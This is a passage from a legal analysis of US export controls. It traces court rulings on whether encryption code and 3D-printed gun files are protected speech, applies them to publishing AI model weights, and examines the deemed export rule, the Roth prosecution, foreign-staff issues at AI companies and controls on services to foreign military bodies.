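Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. Someone could type or scan the printed code into a computer, but Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk. Both sides agreed that even a user with the disk had to write some extra routines and compile the code, which means translating it into a form that a computer can run. The legal distinction therefore depended on how much work remained for the user.

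The ruling was largely limited to Karn's disk. Richey did not decide whether the government could control the book or rule on source code without comments, though he described such code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". After control of commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back in 1997, so Richey's First Amendment reasoning never bound other courts.

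### A licence to publish Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, a procedure that turns data into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The State Department controlled the export of ciphers but not hash functions, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher.

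Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle as an academic paper, as two programs in the C language, and as English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word. The department told him that he needed a licence for all of them. After he sued, it said that he could export the paper without a licence but that it still restricted the programs and the instructions, so its control on cryptographic software covered some ordinary English text.

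Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that his source code was speech. Later that year she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them, partly because they singled out encryption software. She ordered Commerce not to enforce them, but the order was on hold while the government appealed.

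The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) relied on a Supreme Court principle that the government may not require a licence that officials can refuse as they please, even for a manner of speaking that it could ban outright for neutral reasons.

Fletcher thought the Commerce rules gave officials "boundless discretion". Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific guidance. The agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but could not go to court. The department had to answer the appeal "within a reasonable time".

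The principle about permits applies only to rules with a close connection to expression, so Fletcher also had to decide whether source code was expressive. She reasoned that people write it for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until a compiler translates it. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, later pointed out that this conclusion depended on evidence about one field, cryptography, where researchers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work. Fletcher left open whether object code, the compiled form, could be expressive too. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented from Fletcher's opinion, saw encryption source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics also used it to explain the machine.

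The government could not defend the rules by saying that they affected only foreign readers. Fletcher noted that the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen. The rules also limited what he could show Americans, because they counted posting encryption code on an ordinary website as an export.

In September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the court eventually called off the rehearing as moot. EFF, which supported Bernstein's suit, describes the outcome as a ruling that the First Amendment protects source code. The panel did hold this in May 1999, but its opinion was withdrawn less than five months later and binds no court. Judges can still follow its reasoning if they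 find it persuasive.

### Junger's course website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled encryption software. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. Junger sued without applying for a licence. The district judge ruled against him, reasoning that the function of encryption source code outweighs its expressive content.

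The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In his view, a program's function does not remove that protection, but it matters when a court decides whether the government may restrict the program.

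Like Richey, Martin said that intermediate scrutiny should apply, but he described a more demanding version. The government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that its rules would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". Under that standard, Karn's point that ciphers were already available abroad would help his case somewhat, because a control on one American's website may do little if foreigners can get equally good code elsewhere.

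Martin did not apply the test. The record did not settle whether national security outweighed the free exchange of code, and Commerce had just changed its rules, so he sent the case back for the district court to consider the new rules. His holding that source code is protected binds federal district courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It did not strike down any export rule or extend to object code.

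A court can treat code as protected speech and still uphold a ban on distributing it. Krause recounts a copyright case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a man had posted source and object code for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit in New York presumed that both kinds of code were protected when one programmer used them to communicate with another, but said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at the program's capacity to unlock discs.

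### The Liberator files

From late 2012, Defense Distributed posted free files that anyone could download to 3D-print gun parts and a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It also developed files for the lower receiver of the AR-15 rifle, the only part that US law treats as a firearm and the one that normally carries a serial number. Federal law generally lets Americans make guns for their own use, so the federal dispute was about letting people outside the US download the files.

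On 8 May 2013, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that it might have released ITAR-controlled technical data without approval. It told the organisation to take the files down until officials had decided whether the files needed a licence. Defense Distributed complied. By then, people had downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times, and copies remained on The Pirate Bay and other sites. Officials had easily found the possible breach, which the national press had covered, but they could not retrieve the copies.

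Defense Distributed then asked for a ruling on each file. The regulations set a target of 45 days, but officials took nearly two years and decided that most of the files needed a licence. Their decision did not rely on the files being secret. The ITAR's public-domain exclusion did not help Defense Distributed, because the department maintained that a person needed its approval before putting technical data in the public domain. The EAR's exclusion for published information generally does not require such approval.

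Defense Distributed sold the Ghost Gunner, a small computer-controlled milling machine that let an owner with little skill finish a metal AR-15 receiver. The State Department restricted exports of the files the machine used to make the receiver, but not exports of the machine or its manual.

In 2015 Defense Distributed sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let it publish its gun files while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015). The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in September 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech.

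In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), Judge Eugene Davis weighed the harm of wrongly refusing a preliminary injunction against the harm of wrongly granting one. If the court refused it and Defense Distributed later won, the organisation would have lost its rights for a time. If the court granted it and the government later won, files posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever". Defense Distributed pointed out that the Liberator files were already widely available online. Davis answered that the organisation also planned to post new files, including those for the Ghost Gunner.

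Judge Edith Jones dissented. She wrote that in nearly forty years of munitions export controls, the department had never tried to stop anyone from posting files on the internet. She considered the restriction an unlawful prior restraint and also content-based, which would call for a stricter test than the district court had used. In her view, the majority had accepted a national security claim without examining it, after the organisation had already been unable to publish for more than three years.

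Davis's reasoning would favour the government in almost any early dispute over a file that people can copy, because harm from publication may be permanent while harm from delay can be described as temporary. The decision therefore matters in practice, although it does not settle who should finally win. Davis expressly left open whether the files were speech, which test applied, whether posting a file is an export, and whether the licensing system was a prior restraint. The full Fifth Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, although five judges voted to rehear it.

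### From a settlement to a special rule

No court answered those questions, because the State Department settled in June 2018. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files, to exempt them temporarily from the munitions list while it worked on a permanent change, and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the organisation's legal costs.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the release. On 31 July, the day before Defense Distributed planned to make the files widely available, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the exemption. In November 2019 he ruled that the exemption was unlawful because the department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous. He based the ruling on administrative law and did not decide whether the Constitution protected the files.

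In January 2020, the government published rules to move many civilian firearms and the technical data for them from the ITAR to the EAR. Posting the gun files would then have taken them outside the EAR, so the Commerce Department wrote an exception into section 734.7(c).

Under that section, software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, remains controlled after someone posts it on the internet if it is in an electronic format and ready for insertion into a machine that would make the item. G-code, which directs a milling machine, is one such format. The rule does not cover a printed book of gun designs, a distinction much like the one between Karn's book and his disk. A person who wants to post a covered file where foreigners can download it generally needs a licence.

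More than twenty states challenged the transfer, and a judge in Seattle kept the gun files on the munitions list in March 2020. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in 2021, by two votes to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The same bar had defeated Karn's earlier challenge to an export control.

Defense Distributed resumed publishing on its website in 2020, but no longer to everyone. According to Krause, it screens visitors and refuses those outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The screening does not affect people who get older files from another site.

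### The Third Circuit in 2026

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its gun files to residents of the state. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing a gun or gun part to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Although this is a gun law rather than an export control, the suit over it produced the most detailed appellate ruling so far on when code counts as speech.

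The case moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years before the Third Circuit decided it on 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Krause, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, distinguished two questions that the slogan "code is speech" treats as one: whether the First Amendment applies to the code at all (coverage), and whether it stops the government from restricting the code (protection).

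Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but the publisher must show that the particular use being restricted communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is outside the First Amendment, so the government can restrict it without passing even intermediate scrutiny. Under Martin's approach, by contrast, function matters only after a court has accepted that source code is protected.

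Krause rejected Martin's comparison with music. She reasoned that playing or composing from a score is always expressive, but code can also do things that express nothing. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had observed that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of doing so, but the kick is still not protected speech. She also cited cases on aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

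Krause's test requires a judge to consider whether the code is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys. She did not apply the test to the gun files because she thought the complaint gave too little detail about them. It listed file types but not which ones could run a printer or what any of them communicated. Some files, such as a text file about federal gun statutes, evidently posed no problem under the state's law. The district judge had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add detail, but it declined.

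The complaint made one technical claim that applies beyond guns. It described the design files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves but need a printer and other software. Krause said only that such files might not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code.

Krause also rejected Defense Distributed's objection that the law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to program a printer. Defense Distributed argued that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause answered that a court can determine as a matter of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun, whoever is using it.

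Both sides have described the result in ways that suit them. The gun-control group Everytown had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, and Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the result as a broad victory for gun regulation. This overstates the ruling, because the judges never decided whether the Constitution protects a well-described gun file. The Second Amendment Foundation was the other plaintiff, and its *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to technicalities and gaps in the record. It omits the most important part of the ruling, that publishers in the Third Circuit must now show that their code is expressive.

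Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that technology companies may have benefited from the decision because another appeals court accepted that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a Richmond law journal, describes the decision as both a new test and a new obstacle. The journal article's description is probably more accurate for a company whose program mostly performs tasks for its users.

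On 10 April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or requires further signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). They argue that the appeals courts now disagree on this question. The justices had not yet agreed to hear the case when Josh C reported the filing in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. New Jersey's response was due on 11 September.

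### Applying the cases to model weights

None of these judges ruled on the weights of an AI model. The Commerce Department's January 2025 control on weights left out models that anyone could download, so it did not require a ruling on publishing weights. The Legion suit over the June 2026 order includes a speech argument, but that order concerned access to hosted models. Anyone applying these cases to the publication of weights therefore has to argue by analogy.

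The publisher would first have to argue that weights express something. Fletcher's reason for protecting source code does not apply well to weights, since people don't write them for others to read. Martin's reasoning might extend to weights if a court accepted that researchers exchange ideas about AI partly by exchanging models. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that even object code was protected when programmers shared it with each other, because a skilled person could get information from reading it. Researchers can extract some information from weights, but only through a good deal of analysis.

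Under Krause's test, the answer could vary with the publisher. A laboratory might release weights with a paper so that others could test its claims, which would resemble the peer review that helped Bernstein. A company that released the same weights for customers to run a chatbot would have a weaker case. Its lawyers could argue that a language model produces text, unlike a program that unlocks a DVD. The government could cite the aeronautical charts, which also give people information but are treated by courts as products because people use them as tools.

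Of the files in these cases, the gun files are probably the most similar to model weights. Many consist largely of coordinates that no one would read as text, and like weights they do nothing until other software uses them. But a person can open a design file and see the shape of the part, and there is no equally direct way to see what weights contain. This makes it harder to prove that weights communicate ideas.

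Even if a court found weights expressive, the government could defend a restriction by arguing that it targets what the model can do, such as break into computers. *Corley* supports that kind of argument. A rule based on computing power or measured hacking ability would look more content-neutral than one based on the subjects a model can discuss. Jones's dissent suggests the reply that a rule singling out files about one subject is content-based even if officials call it a control on function.

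The outcome would then depend largely on how closely the judge examined the evidence. Under Richey's approach, it would hardly matter that foreign developers had already released similar models, while under Martin's the government would have to show that keeping this particular model offline would materially reduce the danger. A restriction would be easier to defend if the model were far ahead of its rivals than if it had several close substitutes.

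The publisher could also challenge the licensing procedure. Fletcher objected to vague standards, an open-ended wait and the lack of any appeal to a court, and a licence requirement for publishing weights could have the same faults. But her reasoning depends on the rule being closely connected to expression, so a publisher who failed to show that weights were expressive would probably lose this argument too. Even a successful challenge might not allow unlicensed publication for long, because the government could write clearer standards, set deadlines and allow appeals, then require a licence again.

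Timing could matter as much as any of these arguments. If a developer asked to publish while its case continued, a judge who followed Davis would probably refuse, because nobody could recall the copies if the government later won. If the developer had already released the weights, an order to take them down would not remove the copies people had made. As with the Liberator files, the order could do more to prevent the next release.

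## Sharing technology with foreign nationals at home: the deemed export rule

Under the deemed export rule, a company may need a licence to show its technology to even one foreign engineer in its own building. This applies even if the company otherwise keeps the technology secret, whereas Karn, Bernstein, Junger and Defense Distributed wanted to make their files public. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) says the rule exists because someone who learns about a technology in the United States can readily take that knowledge abroad.

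### How an employer applies the rule

Suppose the Ohio toolmaker hires a foreign engineer to help design its next milling machine. The EAR do not regulate employment, so the firm can hire her without an export licence, but it needs one before it shows her any technology that it could not send to her country without a licence. The firm therefore has to classify the technology, work out which country counts as hers, and check whether a licence exception applies.

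A release of technology can happen in any design meeting a foreign national attends. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, no method discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. The Bucy report had taken much the same view.

Naturalised citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. The exemption fits the rule's premise, since people who have settled in the country are less likely to take what they know abroad. But it depends on immigration status alone, so it covers a green card holder who arrived from Iran last year but not a Briton who has worked in Ohio for ten years on temporary visas.

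The rule also excludes object code, which reveals much less to a reader than source code does. The EAR treat object code much like a machine, which a foreign employee in the United States may operate without a licence as long as nobody shares controlled technology about it with her. If she e-mails the object code to her home country, that is an ordinary export.

A foreign national's employer matters as well as their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian national on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List. The American host needs a licence to share any technology subject to the EAR with him, even technology not otherwise controlled for India, because he still works for the listed organisation. If he had left that job, the ordinary rules for India would apply.

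### An engineer with two nationalities

Suppose the toolmaker's new engineer was born in Iran, later also became a Canadian citizen, and works in Ohio on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, the firm treats a release to her as an export to Canada because that is her most recent citizenship. It could generally show her the drawings for its 2B001 machine without a licence.

If the drawings were for a missile part, the ITAR would apply. As Boston College explains to its researchers, a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The firm would need the State Department's approval for Iran as well as Canada, and the department's policy is to refuse exports to Iran.

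| Engineer's status | Destination under the EAR | Destinations under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian, then also Canadian | Canada | Iran and Canada |
| Canadian, then also Iranian | Iran | Iran and Canada |
| Either of these, with a US green card | None | None |

The order in which a person acquired her passports determines the result under the EAR, although it is weak evidence of her loyalties. When someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

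### Research that its authors mean to publish

A university physics department may have students from thirty countries, and most of them never need an export licence. The main reason is National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

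The directive followed a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it. The directive therefore made classification the means of control. An agency should decide whether to classify federally funded research before it awards the grant. If the research is not classified, the government may not restrict it or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

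Export control laws are statutes, so the directive did not settle how they applied to university laboratories. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole for renewed control. Researchers lose the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research if they accept restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor that insists on approving a paper before publication can therefore turn an exempt project into one that needs licences.

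The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not necessarily the equipment used. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student studies how metal behaves when a controlled milling machine cuts it, and plans to publish the findings. The findings are exempt, but the manufacturer's confidential instructions for the machine may still be controlled technology.

How often that matters depends on the word "and" in the EAR's definition of "use", which lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. If all six are necessary, a student who only learns to operate the machine has not received "use" technology. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted BIS to treat any one of the six as enough. Research universities objected strongly, according to COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). BIS proposed tougher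 rules in 2005 and withdrew them the following year, according to FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy*.

The committee that BIS then set up found a flaw in the existing reading, which allowed two people working together to learn three of the six functions each and so have all six between them without a licence. It still preferred to keep "and" if the government did not replace the system, because researchers understood and relied on that reading.

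### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He also owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices to help control the flight of small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

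According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth knew from the outset that the project's type of funding implied export controls. He signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls for the second phase, which involved wind-tunnel and flight tests. The contract also barred foreign nationals from the project, so he could hardly treat it as open university research.

Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected to Dai. They agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it, but Dai eventually got the project's weekly reports. He also worked with the Force Stand, an apparatus built to test the actuators. Another student, Sirous Nourgostar of Iran, had access to the stand several times.

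When Roth proposed Nourgostar as Dai's successor, Sherman objected again and Roth turned to the university for support. He told its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the research was military but already in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled, and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

Roth left for China in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal to a Pentagon research agency that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but while in China he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's e-mail account.

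In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of unlicensed export and one count of wire fraud. Judge Thomas Varlan sentenced him to four years in prison. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes this as the first conviction for a deemed export. Roth broke the arms export law and the ITAR, not the EAR, by letting foreign nationals in Tennessee see controlled information. The EAR's deemed export rule covers the same kind of act.

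Judge Boyce Martin, who had written the *Junger* opinion, upheld the convictions in January 2011. Roth argued that his data were not yet military, because the project would test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft before fitting them to a military one. Martin answered that the ITAR cover information required for design and development as well as production, and that the whole project was meant for military drones. Researchers therefore have to follow the rules even before a weapon exists.

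The appeal also settled, for the Sixth Circuit, what the government must prove about a defendant's state of mind. The Arms Export Control Act punishes only wilful violations. Roth wanted the jury to acquit him unless he knew that the specific items were on the munitions list, and an Eighth Circuit case appeared to support him. Martin followed several other circuits and a Supreme Court ruling on unlicensed gun dealing, and held that a defendant need only know that the conduct is unlawful. An honest mistake is still a defence, but the warnings from Sherman and Witherspoon weakened any such claim by Roth.

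They also undermined his argument about the laptop. Roth said he had never opened the Pentagon proposal and could not have known what was in it. Martin thought a jury could infer that Roth knew the contents, since the proposal built on the controlled project and Roth had discussed Boeing's information with Sherman. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

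Roth's case had an unusual amount of evidence. He had signed a contract, received written advice and argued with colleagues who could later describe what he knew. There is no such evidence when two engineers discuss a drawing over lunch.

### What auditors found

In fiscal year 2003, BIS processed 12,446 licence applications, of which about 846 were for deemed exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) found that BIS never inspected licence holders to see whether they complied with their licence conditions, such as limits on which projects or computers a foreign employee could use. BIS said it lacked the resources.

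The inspectors also found a controlled five-axis machine tool at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a laboratory that hosted about 45 foreign guest researchers at a time. It was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual. Officials there did not know that the rule could apply to equipment in fundamental research, even though their agency is in the same department as BIS.

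The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by former Lockheed Martin head Norman Augustine, reported similar figures in 2007. BIS received about 900 applications a year. It approved about 85%, rejected less than 1% and returned the rest, often because the applicant had not needed a licence. Three companies had submitted 54% of recent applications. The committee concluded that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work outside it.

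According to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2011), the United States approved about 1.05 million specialty work visas in technical fields for people from 13 countries of concern between fiscal years 2004 and 2009. In the same period, BIS licensed releases of controlled technology to 3,178 people from those countries, about 0.3% of the number of visas. The comparison shows how few workers the licensing system examined, but it does not measure violations, because many visa holders worked with uncontrolled technology.

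Enforcement was also limited. Over those six years BIS fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorised releases. It screened 54,000 overseas visa applications for possible deemed exports in 2001, but only 150 in 2009, after it switched to following up leads. Confusion over the rule also wasted effort. One federal agency applied for 37 licences on Commerce's advice, then waited 17 months to learn that it did not need them.

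The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has far more work today. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. That total covers all types of export, including deemed exports.

### The security case and the talent case

GAO supported the security case with intelligence reports and accounts from law enforcement officials of foreign businesspeople, scientists and engineers getting unauthorised access to dual-use technology inside the United States. The public version of the audit does not name the countries or give a total. The inspector general argued that the rule had gaps because someone from a country of concern could acquire a less restricted nationality and then receive technology without review. The inspectors recommended counting country of birth too, but the Bureau of Industry and Security still counts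 only the latest nationality.

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee doubted that a stricter version of the same test would help much. Most export violations of any type that it knew of involved American citizens, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. It also argued that rivals could get most of the knowledge elsewhere. It favored openness partly because non-citizens were earning two-thirds of the engineering doctorates that American universities awarded. Companies with laboratories in several countries could also move research abroad if the rules kept their employees from sharing it.

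These figures show that American research depended on foreigners, but not how many of them the rule drove away. With fewer than ten refusals a year, refusals alone cannot have done much harm. Delays, paperwork and employers who avoided hiring anyone who might need a licence probably did more, but the count of refusals doesn't include these effects.

The committee wanted stronger protection for a short list of technologies with serious military uses, and a fuller assessment of each person, including past residence, activities and probable loyalties. It proposed letting qualified companies and universities become "Trusted Entities", whose staff could share less sensitive information internally without separate licences. Twelve business groups thought this impractical and feared it would damage American technological leadership, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE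 Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The government kept the nationality test.

In October 2022 US officials restricted exports to China of technology for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but exempted releases to Chinese nationals in the United States from the new licence requirement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. A year later the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that the exemption could pose a significant risk of releasing technology to China's military. Officials had presumably weighed this risk against the number of Chinese engineers in the American chip industry.

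### How other countries handle it

In 2007 the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control groups that required licenses for deemed exports. The other members relied mainly on visas, intelligence and commercial secrecy.

The United Kingdom still does much of its screening before people arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, researchers and postgraduate students of many nationalities need a government certificate to work in certain sensitive subjects. British export law covers transfers inside the country mainly when the person sharing the technology knows it is for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

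Japan restricts the sharing of controlled technology with residents who are under foreign influence. Previously, people could share it freely with foreigners who had lived in Japan for six months or worked for an office there. A clarification that took effect in May 2022 requires a licence for releases to residents who work under contract for a foreign government or company, receive substantial income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. This requirement can apply to Japanese citizens, so it covers a risk that the American rule does not cover. However, an employer may be able to learn of such payments only by asking the employee.

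Australia moved closer to the American model with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which made it an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The law exempts Australian permanent residents, fundamental research, and citizens of a list of partner countries. An Australian university can therefore share technology with a German colleague without applying for a visa check or an individual licence, which makes it easier than sharing with a Chinese colleague.

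### Foreign staff at AI companies

Unlike universities, companies that develop leading AI models keep their best models and much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so the fundamental-research exclusion does not cover that work. Whether they need a licence for a foreign employee then depends on what the employee sees.

A company needs a licence to show source code to a foreign employee only if the code is controlled for the employee's country. Model weights are harder to classify. Like object code, they can run without the user understanding them. If officials treated weights as object code, a company could give them to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. If officials treated weights as technology, both acts could need a licence.

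Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or break into computers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it, even if the model itself is not controlled. For example, if an unreleased model correctly explains how to produce a toxin and nobody has published that answer, a foreign tester who reads it may have received controlled technology. If the model had repeated a public textbook, the exclusion for published information would normally apply.

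The company cannot classify an answer before the model produces it, and the foreign specialist may be best qualified to judge whether it is correct. Requiring a licence for each answer would be unworkable, so companies and officials have to decide in advance who may run which tests.

The Information reported that some officials had considered a much broader restriction, barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but left it out of a June 2026 executive order after industry objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire. But the Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models that month cut off the company's own foreign staff for about two weeks.

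Homeland Security Newswire instead proposes a published framework for vetting foreign employees according to the risk of their access. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also from June 2026, already provides part of the means. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including help with personnel vetting. Government agencies may know of a candidate's foreign ties that an employer cannot discover, and a published standard would let companies plan their hiring.

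Vetting would fit the threat better than a ban based on nationality, but it would be slower and would require officials to judge loyalty, which business groups in 2008 thought impractical. It is easiest to justify for the small number of people who can copy model weights or see unfiltered results from weapons tests. Vetting only foreigners would miss the citizens who, in the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's experience, committed most export violations.

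## Services by US persons to foreign military and intelligence bodies

Section 744.6 of the EAR requires US persons to get a licence before using their skills to help foreign weapons programmes and some foreign military intelligence services. This applies wherever in the world they work, even if everything they work with is foreign. The deemed export rule, by contrast, covers what foreigners learn in the United States. Section 744.6 overlaps with the State Department's rules on military services, which prosecutors used in the two criminal cases below.

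### What counts as support

Suppose an American sales agent in Singapore arranges for a German-made milling machine to go to a missile factory in China. The machine contains no American parts or technology, so it is not subject to the EAR. The agent still needs a licence, because she is a US person and knows what the machine is for.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as in force in August 2026, bars US persons from supporting five things without a licence. Four are activities involving nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and complete plants for making chemical weapon ingredients. The fifth is a military-intelligence end use or end user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a country such as Iran that the United States embargoes or lists as supporting terrorism.

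A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance body of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The definition excludes China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency, and ordinary infantry brigades, which are not intelligence or reconnaissance bodies.

"Support" includes shipping a foreign item between two foreign countries, transferring it within one, or facilitating either. It also includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of the five. The rule's examples include repairs, financing, freight forwarding and negotiation.

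Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. The agent in Singapore therefore can't protect herself by not asking where the machine is going. The word "may" makes the test stricter still, because it is met if she knows only that her work could help the factory.

BIS can also send a US person an is-informed letter saying that a particular activity needs a licence, but the rule applies even to people who get no letter. BIS refuses applications to support the weapons activities if the help would make a material contribution to them, and applies a presumption of denial to applications to support military intelligence. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

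The control was originally meant to limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the agency first restricted such activities by US persons in 1991, and a 1994 executive order directed it to continue. ECRA added foreign military intelligence services in 2018, and BIS implemented that addition in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

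In December 2022, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 widened ECRA to cover "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS now has the power to regulate help from US persons to an ordinary army, a civilian spy agency or a police force. It has not yet used that power in section 744.6.

### Defense services under the ITAR

Under the ITAR, a defense service includes helping a foreign person design, make, repair, operate or use a defense article. It also includes providing technical data and giving foreign forces military training, including informal instruction and advice. A US person normally needs a technical assistance agreement to provide these services. This is a contract with the foreign customer that the State Department reviews and can attach conditions to.

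The approval requirement applies even if the American uses only public information. A retired Navy pilot, for example, needs approval to teach a foreign squadron how to land a jet on an aircraft carrier, even if the material comes from a published book that anyone may buy. The ITAR's exclusion for information in the public domain does not extend to teaching it. The State Department's policy is to refuse approval for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

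Section 744.6 does not require a BIS licence for an activity that already needs a licence from another department. For example, an American who wants to help a foreign army operate its missiles needs a licence from the State Department but not a second one from BIS.

### American hackers in Abu Dhabi

The American company CyberPoint supplied former US intelligence staff to a hacking programme run for the United Arab Emirates. Reuters later identified the programme as Project Raven. CyberPoint had a technical assistance agreement for the work, which, according to the Justice Department, barred the programme from targeting Americans and required US approval before the staff shared information on breaking into computers.

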